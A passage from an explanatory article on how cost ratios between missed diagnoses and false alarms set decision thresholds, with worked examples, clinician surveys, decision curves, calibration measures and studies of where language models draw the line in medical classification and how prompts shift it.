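Doctors often admit patients with chest pain to rule out a heart attack. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) lists infections, falls, false positive tests, unnecessary procedures and expense as the risks of a needless admission. It cites a federal report in which 4% of hospital patients caught at least one infection during their stay.

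Follow-up tests can do harm without any benefit. ALiEM, an education site for emergency physicians, summarizes studies of stress testing in low-risk patients with chest pain. The tests led to more cardiac catheterizations, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries, but not to fewer deaths or heart attacks. Tomaszewski, who led the writing of the American College of Emergency Physicians' policy on such patients, says in *Despite Excessive Testing for Low-Risk Chest Pain* that "we cannot pick up every single case" without too great an increase in costs, incidental findings and harm.

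Some harms fall on people other than the misdiagnosed patient. A healthy person in a hospital bed may delay the care of someone who needs it, and staff who start to ignore a tool because most of its alarms are false will also ignore some true ones. These harms depend on the number of false alarms. An emergency department might handle nine a week without trouble but not nine hundred, so treating every false alarm as equally harmful is a simplification.

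For a disease such as stroke or sepsis, a missed diagnosis is clearly worse on average than an unnecessary workup, but that doesn't establish how much worse. The size of the difference matters because false alarms far outnumber misses when a disease is rare.

### From a cost ratio to a decision threshold

The cost ratio is the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative. Once someone chooses this ratio, it determines the probability of disease above which a positive label is the better choice.

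Suppose the patient has the disease with probability p. A positive label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of FP. A negative label is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × cost of FN. The positive label is better when its expected cost is lower, which happens when p is above

decision threshold = cost of FP / (cost of FP + cost of FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the positive label is better whenever the chance of illness is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of being ill, labeling everyone negative causes five misses on average, which are as bad as 100 false alarms. Labeling everyone positive causes 95 false alarms on average, so the positive label is slightly better even though it is usually wrong. If the chance were 4%, labeling everyone negative would be as bad as 80 false alarms and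 labeling everyone positive would cause 96, so the negative label would be better.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the medical version of this rule in 1980, and Charles Elkan derived it for computer classifiers in 2001. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) write Pauker and Kassirer's threshold as harm / (harm + benefit), where harm comes from treating a healthy person and benefit from treating an ill one. The two forms are equivalent because a patient whose illness is missed loses the benefit of treatment. Neither form shows whether a language model shifts its threshold when a prompt states how serious each error is.

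The harm of a miss therefore depends on how well treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a preventive drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of users. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, and a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times, although the disease is the same. By this reasoning, missing an untreatable disease does little harm, apart from losing the value of knowing.

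The threshold works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns a 2% probability of illness to a group of patients of whom 10% are ill, applying a 4.8% threshold will produce needless misses.

### The risks that doctors accept

The same formula works in reverse. If the highest risk at which a doctor would send a patient home is t, the implied cost ratio is (1 − t) / t. Samuels and colleagues asked 126 people at an emergency medicine conference, about two thirds of them attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training), what risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days they would accept when discharging a patient with suspicious symptoms. Such events include death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery. A slide from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) adds a figure for patients:

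| Who accepts the risk | Accepted risk | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the 126 clinicians | 0.01% to 0.1% | 9,999 to 999 |
| 31% of the clinicians, in line with ACEP's 2018 policy | 1% to 2% | 99 to 49 |
| "Some patients", according to the slide | 5% | 19 |

The ratios in the first row are hard to justify by weighing harm to patients. If 4% of hospital patients catch an infection, 999 needless admissions would lead to about 40 infections. The real number would be lower because people with chest pain often leave the hospital quickly, but the admissions would also lead to falls and unnecessary procedures. The event the doctor fears may not be a death. In one study that Samuels and colleagues cite, 58% of major cardiac events were procedures. Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits plays a part, since missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims.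 A doctor's ratio may therefore include harm to the doctor. The respondents were also a small, self-selected group, and the word "missed" in the question may have made them more cautious.

Weighing the harms of testing gives a lower figure. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis that puts the break-even point at a risk of about 2%, below which further testing does at least as much harm as good. That implies that a missed diagnosis is about 49 times as harmful as a false alarm.

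Harskamp and colleagues also asked 313 Dutch family doctors what risk of a missed diagnosis and how many needless referrals they would accept. About 70% would accept at most a 0.1% to 1.0% risk of missing an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency) in a patient without typical symptoms. Three quarters would accept no more than 50 needless referrals for each real case, and the most common answer was 10 to 25. These limits are compatible, even though a 1% risk implies 99 needless referrals for each real case, because the risk threshold applies to the least worrying patient a doctor refers, whereas referrals per case is an average that includes patients at much higher risk. However, doctors can't meet both limits with clinical judgment alone. According to Harskamp and colleagues, a miss rate below 1% would require referring virtually everyone.

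Actual trade-offs can be milder. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* found that one cutoff of a scoring rule for family doctors would lead to 29 more referrals and three fewer missed cardiac events. Many of the surveyed doctors would accept about ten extra referrals for each extra event caught.

An accepted "miss rate" of 1% is measured among the patients whom the doctor sends home, not among those who have an event, so a risk score can meet it with a sensitivity below 99%. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) tested four risk scores for chest pain. One labeled 416 patients low risk, and 4 of these (0.96%) went on to have an event, which meets the usual standard of under 1%. Yet the four scores had sensitivities of 91% to 97%, so they missed 3 to 9 of every 100 patients who had an event.

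### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost combines the two kinds of error into one number:

expected cost = (FN × cost of FN + FP × cost of FP) / number of patients

With more than two possible labels, the formula needs a separate cost for each kind of mix-up.

Suppose that a tool assesses 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It misses 10 and raises 990 false alarms. The hospital could instead do nothing, which would miss all 100, or raise an alarm for everyone, which would cause 9,900 false alarms and no misses. The table gives the total cost of each policy, with one false alarm as the unit and the lowest cost in bold:

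| Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Do nothing | Use the tool | Alarm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **100** | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 16.7% | **500** | 1,040 | 9,900 |
| 11 | 8.3% | **1,100** | **1,100** | 9,900 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2,000 | **1,190** | 9,900 |
| 99 | 1% | 9,900 | **1,980** | 9,900 |
| 891 | 0.11% | 89,100 | **9,900** | **9,900** |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 200,000 | 20,990 | **9,900** |

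The tool prevents 90 misses but raises 990 false alarms, so it is better than doing nothing only if one miss is worse than 11 false alarms. The first row corresponds to accuracy, which is higher for doing nothing (99%) than for the tool (90%). If one miss is worse than 891 false alarms, raising an alarm for everyone is better than relying on the tool.

The thresholds at the two ends of this range also follow from the predictive values. The tool's positive labels are correct 8.3% of the time, and 10 of its 8,920 negative labels, or 0.11%, are wrong. In general, acting on a tool's labels is better than both simple policies only if the decision threshold lies between the share of negative labels that are wrong and the share of positive labels that are correct.

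Medical researchers more often report net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a penalty for the false ones, divided by the number of patients n:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the decision threshold, and t / (1 − t) is one divided by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 20, the tool's 990 false alarms cancel out 49.5 of its 90 true positives, leaving a net benefit of 40.5 per 10,000 patients, or about 0.004. The tool is as useful as one that found 40 or 41 of the ill patients and raised no false alarms. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, and raising an alarm for everyone has a net benefit of minus 395 per 10,000.

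For a fixed set of labels, net benefit and expected cost always rank tools in the same order, since every ill patient is either a true positive or a false negative. The rankings can differ for a model that reports probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues applied both measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9. Net benefit applies that threshold to the model's estimates as they stand, while expected cost uses whichever cutoff gives the lowest total, which was 6% in this group of patients.

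### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so nobody has to state exactly how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm. Treating no one gives a flat line at zero. The line for treating everyone starts near the prevalence and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A tool is worth using at thresholds where its line is above both.

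Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have the high-grade form that benefits from early treatment. A hypothetical second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so among 100 men it finds 4 of the 10 high-grade cancers and leads to 9 needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, where one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies, the test's net benefit is (4 − 9/9) / 100 = 0.03, compared with zero for biopsying everyone. But 6 of the 87 men who test negative (6.9%) have high-grade cancer, so anyone with a threshold below 6.9% should prefer to biopsy everyone. A prediction model in the same example does better than biopsying everyone except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer.

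A language model that gives only a label can also have a decision curve. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* treats a positive label as a probability of 1 and a negative label as a probability of 0. As the threshold changes, the labels stay the same and only the penalty for false alarms changes.

The range should cover the cost ratios that informed people hold. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Throughout that range, the model had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a ratio. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) similarly plots a wide range of thresholds but interprets only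 those from 5% to 30%. It uses a range because a single threshold would hide how much the result depends on that choice. For models that report probabilities, Flores and colleagues have developed a score that averages the cost over a plausible range of thresholds.

Knowing how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for two tools to tie is often enough to choose between them. Model A has ten fewer misses than model B but 990 more false alarms, so A is better only if a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. A hospital that puts the ratio between 10 and 50 should choose B. If its range included 99, the comparison would not settle the choice, and a study that named a winner would be misleading.

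### Whose cost ratio to use

Patients differ in which error they fear more. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues describe a younger man with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, and an older man whose doctor doubts the value of early detection. The younger man might want a biopsy at a 3% risk of cancer, and the older man only at 15%. Both thresholds can be reasonable, so no single label from a model suits both men.

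This is a good argument against building one fixed ratio into a tool, but it doesn't support equal weights. A ratio of 1 means refusing a biopsy until the risk of cancer reaches 50%, and Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable. A tool that reports a probability lets each patient apply a personal threshold. If it gives only a label, somebody has to choose one threshold for everyone, and users should know what it is.

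Data on harm can narrow the range of sensible ratios of false alarms to missed diagnoses, but someone still has to judge how many infections or anxious nights are as bad as a death. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that science cannot determine the acceptable balance between referrals and missed cases, and that people outside medicine should join the discussion.

### When a heavy penalty favors alarms for everyone

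If a score gives enough weight to misses, a model can do well by labeling everyone positive. This is a danger when a study reports only sensitivity. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns medical guidelines into a series of yes-or-no questions for the language model GPT-4o. On made-up cases of headache, back pain and possible prostate cancer, the system identified every patient who needed a referral. Most of the cases did need one: 98 of the 128 headache cases, all 99 back pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases. A program that referred everyone would also have had perfect sensitivity, with F1 scores of 0.87, 1.00 and 0.97. The system's F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. Because the prostate set had only five patients who needed no referral, and the back pain set had none, the study had almost no way to detect over-referral outside the headache cases.

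A rule that sets only a minimum sensitivity ignores the number of false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues consider a rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers" and conclude that it has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to meet it varies with specificity and prevalence. Suppose one model finds 89 of 100 cancers with 500 false alarms, and another finds 90 with 5,000. The rule rejects the first and accepts the second, although the second finds only one more cancer and raises 4,500 more false alarms.

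Expected cost and net benefit both count false alarms, and researchers can use them to compare each tool with a policy of raising an alarm for every patient. If that policy comes out best, either the tool is not good enough for the chosen ratio or the ratio is too high. Half of the clinicians in the chest pain survey accepted a risk of no more than 0.1%, which implies a ratio of at least 999. Applying that ratio to the 10,000 patients above would mean treating all of them as ill, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to lower it.

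### When the false alarm is worse

Sometimes a positive label leads doctors to withhold treatment. Vickers and colleagues give the example of surgery to relieve symptoms of advanced cancer. The target condition is death within three months, and patients labeled positive receive supportive care instead of an operation. A false positive denies the operation to someone who would have lived long enough to benefit, while a false negative puts a dying patient through surgery for little gain. If the false positive is three times as bad as the false negative, the cost ratio is 1/3 and the decision threshold is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. The same formula applies as before, but assuming that misses are always worse would give the wrong threshold.

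Some prostate tumors found by cancer screening grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and treating them can leave a man impotent for no benefit. Doctors call the detection of such tumors overdiagnosis. If the target condition is "any prostate cancer", diagnosing a man with a harmless tumor counts as a true positive, so the evaluation doesn't count the harm of treating him as an error. Vickers and colleagues avoid this by making high-grade cancer the target, so diagnosing a harmless tumor counts as a false positive. An evaluation that weights its errors carefully can still favor too much treatment if it defines the disease too broadly.

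### Different harm from the same kind of error

Expected-cost calculations usually give every miss the same weight, although the 52 inpatients with diagnostic errors ranged from unharmed to seriously harmed. An average weight is adequate for comparing two models that miss similar patients, but it can mislead if one model mostly misses people who will come back the next day and the other misses people who won't.

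Suppose that a miss corrected within a day does as much harm as 5 false alarms, and one that nobody corrects does as much as 100. Two models each miss ten patients, so both confusion matrices show ten false negatives. If doctors correct eight of the first model's misses within a day and never correct the other two, the ten misses do as much harm as 8 × 5 + 2 × 100 = 240 false alarms. If they correct only two of the second model's misses within a day and never correct the rest, the total is 2 × 5 + 8 × 100 = 810.

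Researchers can account for differences in harm between errors by weighting each case by the harm an error would cause and adding up the weights of the errors, or by splitting the target condition, for example into "needs care within the hour" and "needs care within two days". Both methods require more judgments and leave fewer patients in each group. Where that is impractical, a study can list each missed diagnosis with the correct diagnosis and the model's advice. Readers can then see whether a patient told to call a doctor in the morning was having a stroke or had a sprained wrist.

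## Where a language model draws the line between positive and negative

The maker of a blood test chooses its cutoff and prints it in the instructions. Nobody chooses a cutoff for a language model that answers "high risk" or "low risk", but its answers imply one, because some patients seem ill enough to get the positive label and others don't. Researchers can locate that cutoff only by testing the model on patients whose diagnoses they know.

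### One curve, many operating points

Suppose that a model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 instead of a label. In this invented example, healthy patients score 30 on average and ill patients 50, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The groups overlap, so every cutoff produces errors. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, three possible cutoffs give these results:

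| Positive label above | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 93% | 31% | 7 | 278 |
| 40 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| 45 | 69% | 7% | 31 | 60 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Here the AUC is 0.92, and the choice of cutoff does not change it.

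A model that returns only labels reveals only one point on its curve, the operating point. Two models could have the curve above, but if one effectively used a cutoff of 35 and the other 45, the second would miss more than four times as many patients. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the second model had less medical knowledge. Software can calculate an "AUC" from labels alone by joining the point to the corners of the plot with straight lines, but the result is the balanced accuracy. In this example it would be between 0.81 and 0.84, while the AUC of the full curve is 0.92.

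The best point depends on the cost ratio. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the total cost is lowest at 35 (418, against 463 and 680 at the other two cutoffs). If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, it is lowest at 45. Liu and colleagues give the general rule, which in terms of the cost ratio is

slope of the curve at the best point = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × cost ratio)

At a prevalence of 10% and a ratio of 20, the slope is 0.45. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as sensitivity rises by at least 0.45 percentage points for each percentage point added to the false positive rate.

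### Similar discrimination, different misses

In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models the records of 288 emergency department visits and asked whether the doctors had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Each model answered yes or no and gave a probability from 0% to 100%. The target condition was a doctor's error, so a false negative was an error that the model failed to flag. Two emergency physicians reviewed every case to provide the reference standard.

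In 191 of the visits, the patient went home but returned within 72 hours and was admitted. The physicians found a missed opportunity in 21 of these. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Misses (of 21) | False alarms (of 170) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 57 | 0.66 |
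| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 35 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 29 | 0.65 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the cases about equally well, but Opus missed almost twice as many errors and raised half as many false alarms. With only 21 positive cases, each AUC is uncertain by about ±0.12, so the models may differ more in how well they rank cases than the table shows.

The line also moved in the other 97 visits, by patients who went to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 24 hours. With the same instructions, Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity fell from 71% to 22% and its specificity rose from 58% to 86%, while its AUC barely changed. GPT-5 had the highest AUC in this group, 0.82, but identified only 6 of the 18 missed opportunities in its yes-or-no answers. A lower cutoff on its probabilities would have raised its sensitivity to at least 80% and spared physicians 43 of the 97 reviews,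 although the researchers chose that cutoff using the same 97 records.

Agreement with doctors was a poor measure of how well a model distinguished positive from negative cases. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the individual physicians but had the lowest AUC in both groups. The physicians found a missed opportunity in only 39 of the 288 visits, so a model that rarely answers yes will usually agree with them.

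Changing the threshold can reduce misses at the expense of more false alarms. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, gave GPT-4o eye photographs from 874 people with diabetes, 190 of whom had more than mild damage to the retina. When the model had to answer true or false, its sensitivity was 57% and its specificity 87%. The team then used the probability that the model assigned to "true" as a score, and picked a cutoff at which the confidence interval for sensitivity stayed above 80%. Sensitivity rose to 88% and specificity fell to 63%. The new cutoff produced about 59 fewer misses and 164 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

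Two measures from signal detection theory separate these changes. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, they are

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × (z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first measures discrimination and the second the strictness of the threshold. For GPT-4o, c went from 0.48 (strict) to −0.42 (lenient), while d′ changed much less, from 1.30 to 1.51.

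A new threshold does not help much if the model discriminates poorly. GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.65 on the same photographs. Raising its sensitivity from 9% to 86% reduced its specificity from 99% to 29%. Even GPT-4o's AUC of 0.83 was well below the 0.94 that Hunt and colleagues cite for retina specialists.

Newer models discriminate better but still differ in their default thresholds. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, on 576 variants of vignettes from the earlier study of ChatGPT Health. The models' stated probabilities had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When a separate prompt asked only whether to go to the emergency department, these three models identified 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false positive rates of 12% to 28%, or about 61 to 143 false alarms among the 512 non-emergencies.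 The sensitivities are less certain than they look, because each vignette had 16 variants, so the 64 emergencies came from only about four different cases.

### Prompts move the threshold

A model's operating point depends on its prompt. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant for the probability that each of 435 patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital. Although this is prediction rather than diagnosis, false positives and false negatives are counted the same way. Four prompts gave nearly identical AUCs, from 0.86 to 0.87, but at a cutoff of 50%, one prompt produced 1 false negative and 216 false positives, while another produced 9 and 115. The first prompt included example patients, all of whom had died, which may have pushed the estimates up.

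*Represented but misread* (2026) found the same pattern when models judged whether texts were AI-written. Prompt changes that should affect only the threshold reliably shifted it in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, but reliably changed discrimination in only three. A study that tests one prompt therefore can't establish how many patients the same model will miss when the public words its questions differently.

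### Three ways to get a graded score

Drawing a whole ROC curve or choosing a threshold requires a score, which a language model can supply in three ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) applies all three to one patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, whom the model diagnosed with appendicitis.

The first is the token probability. A model produces text in fragments called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. In writing "appendicitis", it assigned 32% to "append", then 97% to "icit" and nearly 100% to "is". One common method takes the average, 76%, as the model's confidence. But the last two tokens inflate this average because they are almost certain to follow "append". Multiplying the three numbers gives the probability of the whole word, 31%. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because the answer is usually a single token.

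The second is the share of repeated answers. The model answered appendicitis in 10 of 15 runs, or 67%. This method works with any model, but it requires running each case many times, and 15 runs can produce only 16 different scores. The third is the percentage the model states in its answer, which was 60% here.

Each method can fail to produce a usable score. Some companies don't release token probabilities, and Hunt and colleagues could not draw a curve for Gemini. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), these probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences. Stated percentages may hardly vary from case to case. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, which tested older models on children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

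That test also shows why the wording of the request matters. The researchers asked for confidence in the answer, so they converted a "no" with 90% confidence into a 10% probability of a fracture. But GPT-4o mostly gave low numbers with "no" and high numbers with "yes", as if it were reporting the probability of a fracture. The conversion then turned a confident "no" into a high probability of a fracture. None of the three models' converted scores discriminated better than chance. Asking directly for the probability of the target condition removes this ambiguity.

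### How well calibrated the scores are

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the condition occurs, so that 20% of the patients who receive a score of 20% are ill. Calibration is separate from discrimination, because halving every calibrated score makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the ranking and the ROC curve unchanged.

Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error or the Brier score. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort the scores into bands, find the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

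*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 exam questions, using models from GPT-4o's generation. Token probabilities did somewhat better, with lower Brier scores for every model, though the difference for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against 0.10). These results are for confidence in exam answers and may not carry over to the probability of disease in real patients.

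Token probabilities can still be far too high. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a language model trained on one hospital's records to predict diabetes within a year. Its raw probabilities averaged 21%, but only 6% of the patients developed the disease. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match known outcomes, brought the Brier score to 0.054. Giving every patient a 6% risk would score almost the same, 0.056, so a low Brier score means little by itself when a disease is rare.

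Calibration varies widely among recent models. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, the expected calibration error was 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3, although their Brier scores were similar. Yamin and colleagues tested six models at three reasoning settings each and found most of the 18 combinations poorly calibrated. Training can improve calibration. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts patients' risks from measurements over time, reinforcement learning reduced a model's average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038.

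There is less evidence on repeated answers. In AcuityBench, the models' repeated answers varied much less than the physicians' ratings, which suggests that the share of runs giving a particular answer is often too close to 0 or 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined the two approaches by averaging the stated confidence of the runs that agreed. Additional training reduced this method's calibration error from 18 to 10 percentage points on questions similar to the training data and from 31 to 18 on other questions.

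Kuo and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their results suggest that GPT-5.3 Instant had a large calibration error. They looked for the cutoff with the highest Youden's index, which weights errors so that the best cutoff for a calibrated score equals the prevalence. In their data, 19.7% of patients died. The best cutoff was 16% for a conventional program trained on other patients from the same hospitals, but between 74% and 88% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The familiar cutoff of 50% was therefore a low bar for predicting death with this model.

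### Setting a threshold on one group and checking it on another

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks patients well. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital decide how heavily to weigh a false negative against a false positive, collect a modest number of its own cases with known answers, and add up the weighted errors at each cutoff. The cutoff with the lowest total may be 80% for one model and 15% for another. This works as long as the relationship between scores and outcomes is stable, so the hospital has to repeat the exercise from time to time and whenever the model or prompt changes.

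The hospital should then count errors in a different group of patients. A cutoff chosen to give the best result in one group partly fits chance features of that group, so its error rates there look too low. Hunt and colleagues chose and evaluated their cutoff on the same photographs, so the 88% and 63% may be slightly optimistic. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, the researchers tuned the cutoff on patients from one cohort and applied it unchanged to a second, because adjusting it would have required the second cohort's answers.

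A threshold chosen on one group does not always work well on another. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, used other questionnaires to predict whether students would score above the cutoff on a depression scale, which is not the same as a diagnosis. They chose thresholds using 391 first-year students and tested them on 2,186 second-year students. For a GPT model, the chosen threshold of 0.38 gave a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative labels) of 0.702 on the second-year students, worse than the 0.732 from the default threshold of 0.5. Only 64 of the first-year students were positive, so chance had a large influence on the choice. Prevalence was also higher among the second-year students, at 24% compared with 16%.

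The scores can be unstable. When Yang and colleagues repeated their requests for a third group of students, the GPT model gave inconsistent results for 23.6% of them and a Gemini model for 1.5%. If a patient's score crosses the cutoff from one run to the next, averaging several runs might fix the problem, but choosing the cutoff more carefully won't.

### Telling a model what the errors cost

Instead of applying a threshold to a score, a user can describe the costs in the prompt and leave the model to adjust its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on 768 records from a public diabetes dataset. Each record described a woman by her age, number of pregnancies, blood glucose and five other measurements. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, had to classify her risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. Without any mention of costs, all four leaned toward HIGH:

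| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The researchers then added a sentence saying how serious a miss was relative to a false alarm. They used 11 ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, and three phrasings with the same meaning. Even saying that both errors were equally serious moved every model toward LOW. For the median patient, it cut the odds of HIGH by about 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and 68% in Llama-3.1-70B.

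Their main test compared a cost of 2 with a cost of 20. If misses become more costly, the model should move toward HIGH, and if false alarms do, it should move toward LOW. The researchers measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of HIGH divided by the probability of LOW. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing moved in the right direction both times. They are the first two rows of this table, which also shows two of the failures:

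| Model and phrasing | Misses more costly (should rise) | False alarms more costly (should fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, third phrasing | −1.45 | +0.08 |

Qwen-2.5-7B's answers shifted by the same amount in both cases, which suggests that it responded to the larger number and not to which error it described. With the third phrasing, "a missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen-2.5-32B's answers shifted in the wrong direction both times. When misses were described as more serious, its answer shifted toward HIGH for only 2 of the 768 women.

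A second test checked whether the answers changed in the right order across all five ratios on each side. The same two combinations passed. In these, Llama-3.1-70B's answers were correctly ordered on both sides for 78% of the women, and Qwen-2.5-32B's for 85%. The number of combinations that pass depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. Between ratios of 2 and 10, Llama-3.1-70B's answers moved in the right directions on average with all three phrasings, though only barely with one of them.

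The models seem to fail despite having the information they need. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Liu and colleagues averaged these lists for two groups of prompts, then checked which average a new prompt was closer to. This method separated women with and without diabetes with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional programs trained on such data. It also identified which error the prompt described as worse. It did so perfectly in the early layers, though the difference in wording alone could explain this, and the information was still present in the layers where the model formed its answer. The models apparently represented both the risk of diabetes and which error was worse, but did not reliably combine them.

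These results come from 2024 models that had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and from a small dataset covering one disease. The tests examined only the direction and order of the shifts, so even the two successful combinations may have shifted by the wrong amount.

### Cost instructions in newer models

Yamin and colleagues tried seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on all 1,248 variants of their emergency vignettes and told the models to minimize expected cost. For each ratio, they found the cutoff on a model's stated probabilities that best reproduced its yes-or-no decisions, then converted that cutoff back into a cost ratio.

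With reasoning enabled, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at the extremes. Liu and colleagues' negative result therefore does not extend to the strongest models. The studies also used different tasks and prompts, but the DeepSeek models' improvement with reasoning suggests that reasoning explains part of the difference in results.

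Small models from 2026 still make decisions that contradict their own probability estimates. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by an overlapping team, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 datasets, including medical ones. When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the six. Mentioning costs also changed the models' probability estimates, even though the evidence was the same. Further training made both problems less common, but the models still made many more errors when the prompt described the costs in an unfamiliar way.

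A hospital can avoid both problems by asking the model for a probability in a prompt that doesn't mention the consequences of errors, then applying its threshold with ordinary software. Everyone can then see the threshold, and the hospital can change it without changing the prompt.

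## Several diagnoses or levels of urgency at once

A decision threshold separates two labels, but most diagnostic questions have more than two possible answers. A patient with chest pain could have any of dozens of diseases, and a triage tool such as ChatGPT Health chooses between four levels of urgency. Researchers can still sort the answers into true and false positives and negatives, but they first have to decide what counts as positive, and the results can depend heavily on that decision.

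### One disease against the rest

Suppose that 100 patients with chest pain each have a heart attack, pneumonia or acid reflux, and that a model names one of the three for each patient. In this invented example, it is right about 80 of them:

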